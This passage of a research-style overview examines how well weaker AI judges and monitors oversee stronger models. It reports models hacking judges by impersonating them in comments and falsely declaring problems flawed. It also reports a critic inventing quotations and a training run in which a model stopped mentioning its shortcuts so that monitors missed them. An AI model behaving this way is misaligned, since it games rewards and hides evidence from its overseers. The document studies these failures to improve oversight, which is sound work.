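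The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model started slightly below that level, soon overtook the judge and peaked at 72.6%. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily.

A falling correlation does not prove judge hacking, because the correlation can also fall when a model improves, as it makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to recognise. The effect of fewer mistakes would have been tiny here. A judge with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a correlation of 0.62 when 35% of answers are wrong and 0.61 when 27% are. Neither effect explains why the model got worse at mathematics while its reward rose.

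The model learned some crude tricks, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared that problems were flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself had not changed, so the text it was reading must have caused this.

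When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written reply to fewer than 50 words, the model hacked the judge faster.

Two simple remedies made the problem worse. The first had the judge compare two solutions and choose the better one, on the theory that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. The model hacked this judge faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. The second had the model write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check. The model's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with its reasoning.

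### A critic that competes with the solver

The remedy that worked was a form of debate. The same model played two roles, a solver that wrote the solution and a critic that attacked it. The judge read the solution and the critique before giving its verdict. If the solver's reward was r, the critic's was 1 − r, so one role's reward rose only when the other's fell. Training improved both roles at once, while the judge stayed fixed.

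| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The advantage at the peak is small and based on only three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic helped, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

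More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps when training included a critic. A company without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so with the judge alone it would probably train past that point. However, debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half of each batch on critiques, so slower training may explain part of the delay before any hacking.

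The critic could also hack the judge. In early experiments, its critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalise the critic for exceeding the limit. Even at 150 words, the critic sometimes dominated by using bold text and emphatic language, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. The limits could also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake, which may take more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues believe that without such restrictions, debate training would lead to judge hacking by default.

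The critic's usual instructions, to be honest by confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer, made no lasting difference. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A critic told to attack every solution learned the same behaviour.

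The rewards also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. When Kenton and colleagues gave the solver this instruction, it complied at first, and one solution included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, the solver stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might not stop misleading so easily.

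The weakened judge did better when the solver wrote a rebuttal to the critique and the judge read the solution, critique and rebuttal. Its verdicts stayed accurate longest with a rebuttal, less long with only a critique, and least long with neither. With a rebuttal, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and a critique. The stronger model's arguments could therefore make up for some of the judge's weakness, even though many were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

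One experiment suggests that the judge, and not only the critic, limits how much debate can achieve. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the true answers. It learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing a weak judge of the correct verdict.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which debate worked less well. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. The model could already solve most of its problems before training, which may explain some of the difference.

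### The judge's ability and the gap

In the Gemini experiment, weakening the judge also widened the gap between its ability and the model's, so either the judge's lower ability or the wider gap could have caused the faster hacking. If the damage depends on the gap, as Engels and colleagues' model of oversight would suggest, any fixed judge will eventually be too weak as models improve. If it depends on the judge's own ability instead, a sufficiently good judge might last for several generations of models.

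Wang tried to separate the two explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There were 12 pairs of model and judge, with two to four runs each. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. The depth of hacking was the share of its original catch rate that the judge later lost:

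depth = 1 − (current catch rate / original catch rate).

The smaller model, which solved 33% of the test problems before training, was trained against seven of the judges. The catch rates after training are averages over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC before training | Catch rate before → after | Model's answers accepted, before → step 150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 55% → 1% | 68% → 100% | 9% |
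| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 57% → 1% | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 55% → 9% | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 73% → 11% | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 72% → 24% | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 74% → 14% | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 84% → 53% | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but the model was no more accurate with any of them at step 150. The OLMo-2 1B judge ended up approving almost every answer, while the model's accuracy was 2%. The Qwen2.5 3B judge's catch rate had halved after about 26 steps, or roughly 1,700 scored answers.

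Unlike the Gemini model, Wang's models showed no clear improvement before the hacking began. To check whether the training could improve them at all, Wang repeated it with rewards based on the true answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller model's rose by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the weak judges may not be why it failed to improve. But it still solved 32% of the problems at step 150 with true rewards, so the weak judges do seem responsible for its collapse to 2% or 9%.

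A developer who watched accuracy during training could have missed the lack of progress. With the Qwen2.5 7B judge, the smaller model's accuracy on its training attempts, which involve deliberate randomness, rose from 23% to 47%. Wang examined four pairs and found that the models had mostly become more consistent at giving the answers they already favored. When Wang removed the randomness, their accuracy barely changed.

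The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked ordinary. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5 7B judge scored this answer 0.82. Of 220 such answers from 11 of the pairs, 127 first went wrong in setting up the problem and 54 in arithmetic. They were usually shorter than the wrong answers the judges rejected. A filter for strange phrases or excessive length might have caught the Gemini model's impersonations, but it would have missed these answers.

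Judges that were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones before training tended to lose less of their catch rate. Across all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC before training and the depth of hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

Wang also planned two comparisons that set the explanations against each other. Most of the judges were larger than the models they judged, so the relevant quantity was how far ahead the judge was. Wang measured the judge's lead as

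lead = logit(AUC) − logit(model's accuracy),

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). If the gap sets the pace, hacking should come no sooner when the judge has the larger lead. Each comparison has the larger lead in its first row.

| Comparison | Model and Qwen2.5 judge | Judge's lead | Steps until the judge lost half its catch rate | Depth in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B model, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 82% |
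| 1 | 1.5B model, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.5B model, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 98% |
| 2 | 1.5B model, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 65% |

Both comparisons contradict the gap explanation. The judge with the larger lead over its model lost half of its catch rate 3.5 times sooner in the first comparison and about twice as soon in the second. The lead is an awkward measure because it subtracts a model's accuracy at solving problems from a judge's skill at ranking answers, but ordering the pairs by the ratio of judge size to model size gives the same result.

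The correlations are less decisive. The depth of hacking correlated less strongly with the judge's lead (−0.30) than with the judge's AUC (−0.69), but 12 pairs are too few to establish that the difference is real. The two measures are also closely related, because the lead is a function of the AUC minus a constant for each model, with only two models.

A judge's AUC also depends on the model it is judging. All four judges that Wang paired with both models had a lower AUC on the larger model's answers. The Qwen2.5 3B judge, for example, scored 0.84 with the smaller model and 0.81 with the larger one. This is consistent with the evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder to recognise. If a much stronger model reduced a judge's AUC to near chance, both explanations would predict severe hacking. In Wang's experiment, however, model size had no consistent effect on how quickly or deeply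 a model hacked the same judge.

The experiment barely tests the case that matters most, a judge far weaker than the model it judges. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the model, and it solved nearly as many of the problems (58.5% against the model's 61%). The model hacked it about as quickly and deeply as it hacked the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge. But both judges lost almost their entire catch rate, so the smaller one had little room to do worse. It also came from a different model family, so size was not the only difference. All of Wang's judges answered without reasoning first, and the training procedure, unlike some, did not penalise the models for drifting far from their original behaviour.

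Earlier work, as Wang summarises it, is mixed on how much the overseen model's size matters. Gao and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that size matters little. Raychev and colleagues (2025) varied the sizes of both models in creative writing and also found that the reward model's size mattered more. But Pan and colleagues (2022) found that more capable agents can exploit faulty rewards more, sometimes with a sudden jump at a certain level of capability. Wang's two tiny models could easily both be below such a level.

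A high AUC may also be less reassuring for a judge trained for the job. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang et al., 2026) found that models still hacked the more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones. Wang therefore limits the result to general-purpose models used as judges without further training. Most guardrails are fine-tuned classifiers, so the result may not apply to them.

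A better judge is a sensible precaution under either explanation, but its accuracy before a model is trained against it is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. Even Wang's best judge caught 84% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training but only 53% afterwards. Judges of similar size also differed widely by family. With the smaller model, the 7B and 8B judges lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their catch rates.

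### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Training can also make a monitor less effective by removing the evidence it relies on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

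Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

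A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have caught 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. Judging progress by how often the reasoning mentioned shortcuts would have been even more misleading, because mentions fell by more than half while shortcut use apparently increased.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a similar run where whatever assigned the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

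This kind of training can harm weak monitors the most, because access to a model's reasoning makes up for some of their limited capability. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more advanced reasoning model on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. The model often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning, so GPT-4o didn't need to be capable enough to work it out from the code. Once a model stops stating such plans, a weak monitor has to detect cheating from the actions and outputs alone.

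### One classifier as both reward and monitor

Wang's results show that a classifier used to reward a model during training can be misleading when it is then used to monitor the finished model. The Qwen2.5 3B judge initially rejected 43% of the smaller model's answers to the test problems. After 150 steps of training, it rejected 9%, a drop that a company could mistake for improvement. The model's accuracy had fallen from 33% to 25%, and the judge was catching only about one wrong answer in seven.

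The same classifier can still be worth using as a reward. The Gemini model gained several points of accuracy before it began to lose them, and a critic extended the period of improvement. But the company loses an independent check on the model. After training, the classifier's approval shows mainly that the training worked as designed, because the training aimed to increase that approval.

It is safer to train with one judge and monitor with another that has different blind spots. Wang had the Llama-3.2 3B judge score wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5 judges during training. When the answers had fooled the 1.5B judge, the Llama judge's catch rate was only about 5% lower than usual on the smaller model's answers and somewhat higher than usual on the larger model's. When they had fooled the 3B and 7B judges, its catch rate fell by 7% to 36%, although some of the answers that fooled the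 7B judge were correct. Training against a better judge may therefore produce mistakes that are more likely to fool other judges too.

Separation also fails if developers use the monitor's verdicts in training. Adding flagged outputs to the training data as examples of what to avoid would turn the monitor into a second judge that gives rewards. Choosing the training run with the fewest flags has a similar but much weaker effect, because picking among five runs selects less for evading the monitor than training on thousands of scored answers does. When a monitor finds a problem, developers can look for its cause, such as a coding task whose tests are easy to cheat, and fix that instead of penalising the flagged outputs.

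The risk is smaller for rules that a classifier can check directly, such as a bank's ban on betting advice. But a model in training may still learn to hint at bets in ways the classifier doesn't recognise.

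## Panels, reference answers and critics

A company that cannot use a better judge can still try to get better judgments. It can take a vote among several judges, give a judge information it lacks, such as a correct answer, or ask it an easier question than whether the work is good. Each method fixes some failures, but extra votes do little to catch mistakes that all the judges miss.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

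How much a panel gains from extra judges depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Suppose n judges make errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error in the panel's average then has a variance of

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With m fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel:

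n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges. A hundred count as 1.98, and adding more can never raise the count above 1/0.5, or 2. If the correlation were 0.1, ten judges would count as 5.3. Finding judges that make different mistakes therefore helps much more than adding judges.

An operator needs ground truth to calculate ρ, because ρ measures how often judges are wrong together. Their agreement rate alone is not enough. For example, the students who rated haiku agreed well as a panel but applied a different standard from the poets'.

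### Nine language models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first two tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third they chose the more likely explanation of some events, and in the fourth the better of two chatbot replies. For the first three tasks, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The last accuracy column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently.

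| Task (1,000 items each) | Effective number of judges | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot replies (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Agreement among all the judges was much weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, they would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such pairs.

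Kohli tried several remedies for the judges' correlated errors. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one with independent errors, even when the weights were calculated using the correct answers.

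Many of the items are ambiguous, so some of the "shared errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not choose. Ambiguity cannot be the main explanation, though, because the panel still counted as only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

The comparison with the best single judge also slightly understates the value of panels, because an operator needs ground truth to identify the best judge. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by about 4.5 points. A panel can protect an operator from choosing a bad judge, but it protects much less against mistakes that language models in general tend to make.

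### More capable models, more similar mistakes

The correlation may be getting worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Without correcting for it, accurate models would look similar because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, likewise found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

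Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend, because two good models that both give the right answer are then marked as making the same mistake. The trend is also limited evidence about weak judges, because the grouping compares models of similar ability.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. On average, the score a judge gave a model had a correlation of 0.84 with how similar the two models were. Part of that correlation arises because good judges resemble accurate models, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

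### Faults that neither the writer nor the judge notices

A judge can also make the same errors as the model it is judging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took answers to 500 difficult requests, such as programming and mathematics problems. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert faults, for instance by reversing a condition or deleting an essential detail. A writer model then revised each flawed answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment explaining the fault and once without. A judge saw both revisions, but not the comment, and chose the one it considered better or declared a tie.

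The informative cases are those where only the revision written with the comment had removed the fault.

| Writer | Judge | Judge chose the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |

The judge did well only when it was much more capable than the writer. A tie counted as a failure, so 54.6% is a better result than the same score would be in a forced choice between two answers. The rows for the two writers also cover different faults. Gemini 3 Flash could repair most faults unaided, so its rows include only the 205 that it could not.

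To allow for this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge only pairs written by Qwen3-8B. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could repair the fault by itself, and 72.2% when it had needed the comment. A model is therefore a worse judge of faults it cannot fix without help. The comparison used only one model as a judge, so it is less clear whether these faults are hard only for related models or for any judge of similar ability.

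The researchers repeated the experiment with comments from real conversations, where Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the revision that addressed the comment in only 34% of the cases written by Gemini 3 Flash. That figure is much less trustworthy because the automated check for whether a revision addressed the comment agreed poorly with human annotators on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24), though well on the inserted faults (0.81).

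### Weighting 33 weak verifiers

Combining weak judges has produced large gains in one setting. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and a system called Weaver combined 33 verifiers, none larger than 72 billion parameters, to choose one. On average across four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer and 72.2% for taking the most common one. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%, because none of the 100 answers to the remaining questions was correct.

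Weaver gives more weight to better verifiers, which it identifies mostly from how often they agree. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and verifier i gives the right verdict with probability a<sub>i</sub>, whether the answer is correct or not. Let u<sub>i</sub> = 2a<sub>i</sub> − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect verifier. If verifiers err independently, and verifiers i and j agree on a share A<sub>ij</sub> of answers, then

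2A<sub>ij</sub> − 1 = u<sub>i</sub>·u<sub>j</sub>.

Three verifiers give three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies:

u<sub>1</sub>² = (2A<sub>12</sub> − 1)(2A<sub>13</sub> − 1) / (2A<sub>23</sub> − 1).

If verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 62%, and 2 and 3 on 59%, then u<sub>1</sub> is 0.8 and verifier 1 is 90% accurate. This calculation doesn't require anyone to mark the answers. Weaver solves a more general version of the problem for all its verifiers together, using correct answers for 1% of the questions to estimate how often the overall verdict should be "correct".

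The calculation fails badly if verifiers share errors. Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 are copies of one model with an accuracy of 65%, and verifier 3 is independent and 80% accurate. Because the copies always agree, the formula estimates their accuracy at 100% and verifier 3's at 59%. Real verifiers are rarely exact copies, but any systematic error they share pushes the estimates in the same direction.

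Several differences may explain why Weaver gained so much when Kohli's panel did not. Kohli's judges were about equally accurate, while the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points, so weighting them could help more. Weaver also only had to rank one correct answer above the wrong answers to the same question, so a verifier that was too lenient with every answer did no harm. Having many verifiers did not account for most of the gain. Adding up to 14 more to the best one improved results by at most 8.5%, and the benefit faded as more were added, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute partly to shared errors on hard questions.

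Weaver's success is also weak evidence about large capability gaps. The verifiers for Llama 3.3 70B included models of its own size, and in a smaller test, verifiers with up to 8 billion parameters judged answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers also trained a classifier with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's verdicts, and on graduate-level science questions it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance while using a tiny fraction of the compute. But they trained and tested it on answers from the same model to the same set of questions. Like other fine-tuned judges, it could be less accurate on new questions or on answers from a different model.

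### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

A weak judge may be able to help without giving a verdict. Economists developed *peer prediction* to get honest answers from people when nobody could check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to language models in a four-step procedure.

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
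2. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely it is that one participant, the target, would give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads the answer of another participant, the source, and estimates the same probability again.
4. The source earns the increase in the logarithm of the probability.

The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants, and for every expert if there are several. The reward for one source s, target t and expert is

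log Pr(A<sub>t</sub> | A<sub>s</sub>) − log Pr(A<sub>t</sub>),

where A<sub>s</sub> and A<sub>t</sub> are the two answers. If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% at first and 50% after reading the source's answer, the source earns log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If the source's answer misleads the expert and the probability drops to 10%, the source loses 0.69.

The expert only has to recognize when one answer makes another more or less likely, which is often much easier than deciding which answer is right. The method relies on honest answers having something in common, because they all depend on the same facts, while a false answer usually provides less information about the others.

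Qiu and colleagues tested the method as a source of training rewards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, using 50,000 false answers, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. This second stage used a 135-million-parameter expert and no correct answers. It restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert.

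Another set of tests measured how well the scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers, using copies of one model, some instructed to be honest and others to deceive. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. This may be because a very weak expert can guess little by itself, so it learns more from a good answer.

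If this result held generally, it would reverse the usual pattern, in which a wider gap makes a judge less useful, but the evidence so far is narrower. The gap here is a ratio of model sizes, which is only a rough guide to capability. The deception came from an instruction, and a model that learned to mislead during training might do so more subtly. The honest participants were copies of the same model, so their answers would naturally resemble one another.

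Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone else answers honestly, a participant cannot expect to gain by answering dishonestly. The proof assumes that participants and experts share the same beliefs about which answers tend to occur together. A second proof relaxes this assumption, but it requires a large and varied pool of participants and experts, and it shows only that honesty is approximately the best policy. Neither proof covers participants that coordinate their lies. In the training experiment, only one of the four participants had instructions to deceive.

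Honest participants can also share a mistake, and peer prediction may then reward it. Suppose most of them believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the expert puts the probability that a target will answer "Sydney" at 30%. A source that also answers "Sydney" might raise this to 70% and score 0.85, while one that answers "Canberra" might lower it to 10% and score −1.10. The theory covers honesty about what a model believes, which may be false. If capable models' mistakes are becoming more alike, this weakness will matter more.

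It is also unclear how well the method resists judge hacking. The training used a fixed set of 120,000 pairs of answers, so the model could not keep trying new answers and learning which ones fooled the expert, as models did in the judge-hacking experiments. Peer prediction only ranks answers relative to one another, so it can help a developer compare two models, but not a guardrail or monitor that has to judge a single output.

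### Giving the judge a correct answer

Giving a judge more information can help where combining the votes of several judges does not. In the experiment with inserted faults, the automated check that agreed well with human annotators was a language model that was given the fault. Telling monitors what to check also helped them find leaked data. A *reference answer*, a correct answer that the judge can compare with the one it is marking, helps in a similar way.

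Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. They collected 160 questions on business and finance, with references written by human experts, and added questions from an older test, MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers by language models as correct or incorrect. Without a reference, judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. A correct reference largely solved this problem. Qwen 2.5 7B with good references agreed with the experts more than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references.

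A judge's average score can hide how poorly it grades answers to questions it cannot answer itself. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions in a test, and it agrees with experts on 95% of answers to those questions but only 60% of answers to the rest. Its overall agreement is 88%. If a company uses the judge mostly on questions it cannot answer, its agreement will be closer to 60%.

With a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether a company's tax calculation reaches the same result as the reference, rather than work out whether it is correct. This fixes errors caused by the judge's lack of knowledge, and it should make judge hacking harder, because a confident tone doesn't change the final figure. But a wrong argument that happens to reach the right figure may still pass, and a judge may reject a good answer that differs from the reference.

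References can also be wrong. *No Free Labels* reports that some of MT-Bench's existing references were incorrect, and the researchers had to correct them by hand before using them. A judge that relies on a wrong reference will reject correct answers.

The larger limitation is that someone has to know the correct answer. This is manageable for a test or a training set, because one reference can be used to grade thousands of answers from many models. It rarely works for live traffic, because a company that already had the answer would not need to ask the overseen model.

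Some methods use a small number of correct reference answers to estimate a judge's bias, then correct its verdicts on a much larger set. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of reference answers needed by more than half. If measuring a model's accuracy to a certain precision would take 1,000 reference answers without a judge, it will still take at least 500 with such a judge.

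### Asking a weak model what to improve

A weak judge might also be more useful as a critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have a strong model revise its answer in response to a weak model's criticism, whereas in debate a critic's objections help a judge reach a verdict. The weak model doesn't have to determine whether the answer is right. It might only suggest that the reasoning is incomplete or that a boundary case needs checking.

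Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, revised its answers using comments from a version with 3.8 billion. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required length or format. A weak model can detect what is missing more easily on this task than on science or mathematics questions, where the gains were smaller. On graduate-level science questions, Phi-4's success rate rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. In a similar test on 60 competition mathematics problems, comments from a 1.7-billion-parameter model that solved 40% of the problems raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems.

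Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt rather than from the comments. To test how much comment quality matters, Jin and colleagues let Phi-4 make 16 attempts at each question and counted a success if any of them was correct. They then replaced the comments with one taken from a single attempt at the same question. Where possible, they used a comment that had turned a wrong answer into a correct one or the reverse.

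| Comment used in the revision | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| One that had spoiled a correct answer | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| One chosen at random | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| The one written for that answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One that had repaired a wrong answer | 92.4% | 90.9% |

On the science questions, the quality of the comments mattered greatly. On the instructions, even the worst comments kept about 10 of the 13 points gained, so most of the improvement probably came from Phi-4 looking at its answer again. A better comparison would have let Phi-4 revise its answers without any comment. Selecting the best and worst comments also required an answer key, so an operator without one could not do the same.

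*CritICL* (2026) provides better evidence that the content of criticism can matter. It gives a strong model critiques of mistakes that a small model typically makes on similar questions. The small model supplies the mistakes, and another model explains them. These critiques helped more than generic ones or the small model's wrong answers alone.

Jin and colleagues also used weak critics in training. The strong model wrote eight answers to each question, the weak model commented on them, and the strong model revised them. The researchers kept a comment only if the revised answer was correct and the comment was relevant and useful. They then trained the strong model to write as if it had seen the comment, without showing it the comment. After each round, the updated model produced new answers for the weak model to comment on.

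This raised Phi-4's average success on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% after the last round. The peak probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers found it using the same 121 questions on which they report the result.

The filter required an answer key to identify which revised answers were correct, so the weak critic did not replace ground truth during training. The simpler method of commenting and revising needs no answer key in deployment. Without the filter, misleading comments would have entered the training data, and Jin and colleagues found that such comments can make answers worse.

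Criticizing an answer is easier for a weak model than judging it, because the weak model can suggest a correction that a more capable model can often finish. Criticism can therefore reduce honest mistakes even where the weak model could not have identified them with confidence. But someone still has to decide whether the revised answer is good enough to use, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to find. The method also depends on the strong model trying to improve its answer. A coding agent that has hidden a backdoor in its program could accept every suggestion and leave the backdoor in place.

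## Testing whether a judge still works

The share of mistakes a judge catches in one model's outputs may not hold for the next model. If the judge flags fewer of the new model's outputs, the model may be making fewer mistakes, or the judge may be missing more of them. The operator cannot tell which from the flag rate alone and has to test the judge again on the new model's outputs.

### How an old catch rate misleads

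A judge's flags are a mixture of bad outputs it caught and good ones it wrongly rejected. If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of outputs it flags is

flag rate = b·c + (1 − b)·f.

Solving for b gives the true share of bad outputs:

b = (flag rate − f) / (c − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models acting as judges.

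Suppose a judge flags 3% of outputs and has a false alarm rate of 2%. If its catch rate is 60%, 1.7% of the outputs are bad. If its catch rate has dropped to 17%, 6.7% are bad. Bad outputs that get past the judge make up 0.7% of all outputs in the first case and 5.5% in the second, but the operator sees the same 3% flag rate in both.

A judge's error rates vary with the model it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B judged two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, its catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 53 points on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 18 points on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In mathematics, the differences were 67 and 64 points. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed a similar gap in biology (38 points against 9), which suggests that the gap wasn't only due to Gemma being lenient towards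 a model from its own family.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction still works when the proportion of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. That condition fails if the new model's mistakes are harder to recognise. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

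### A procedure for each new model

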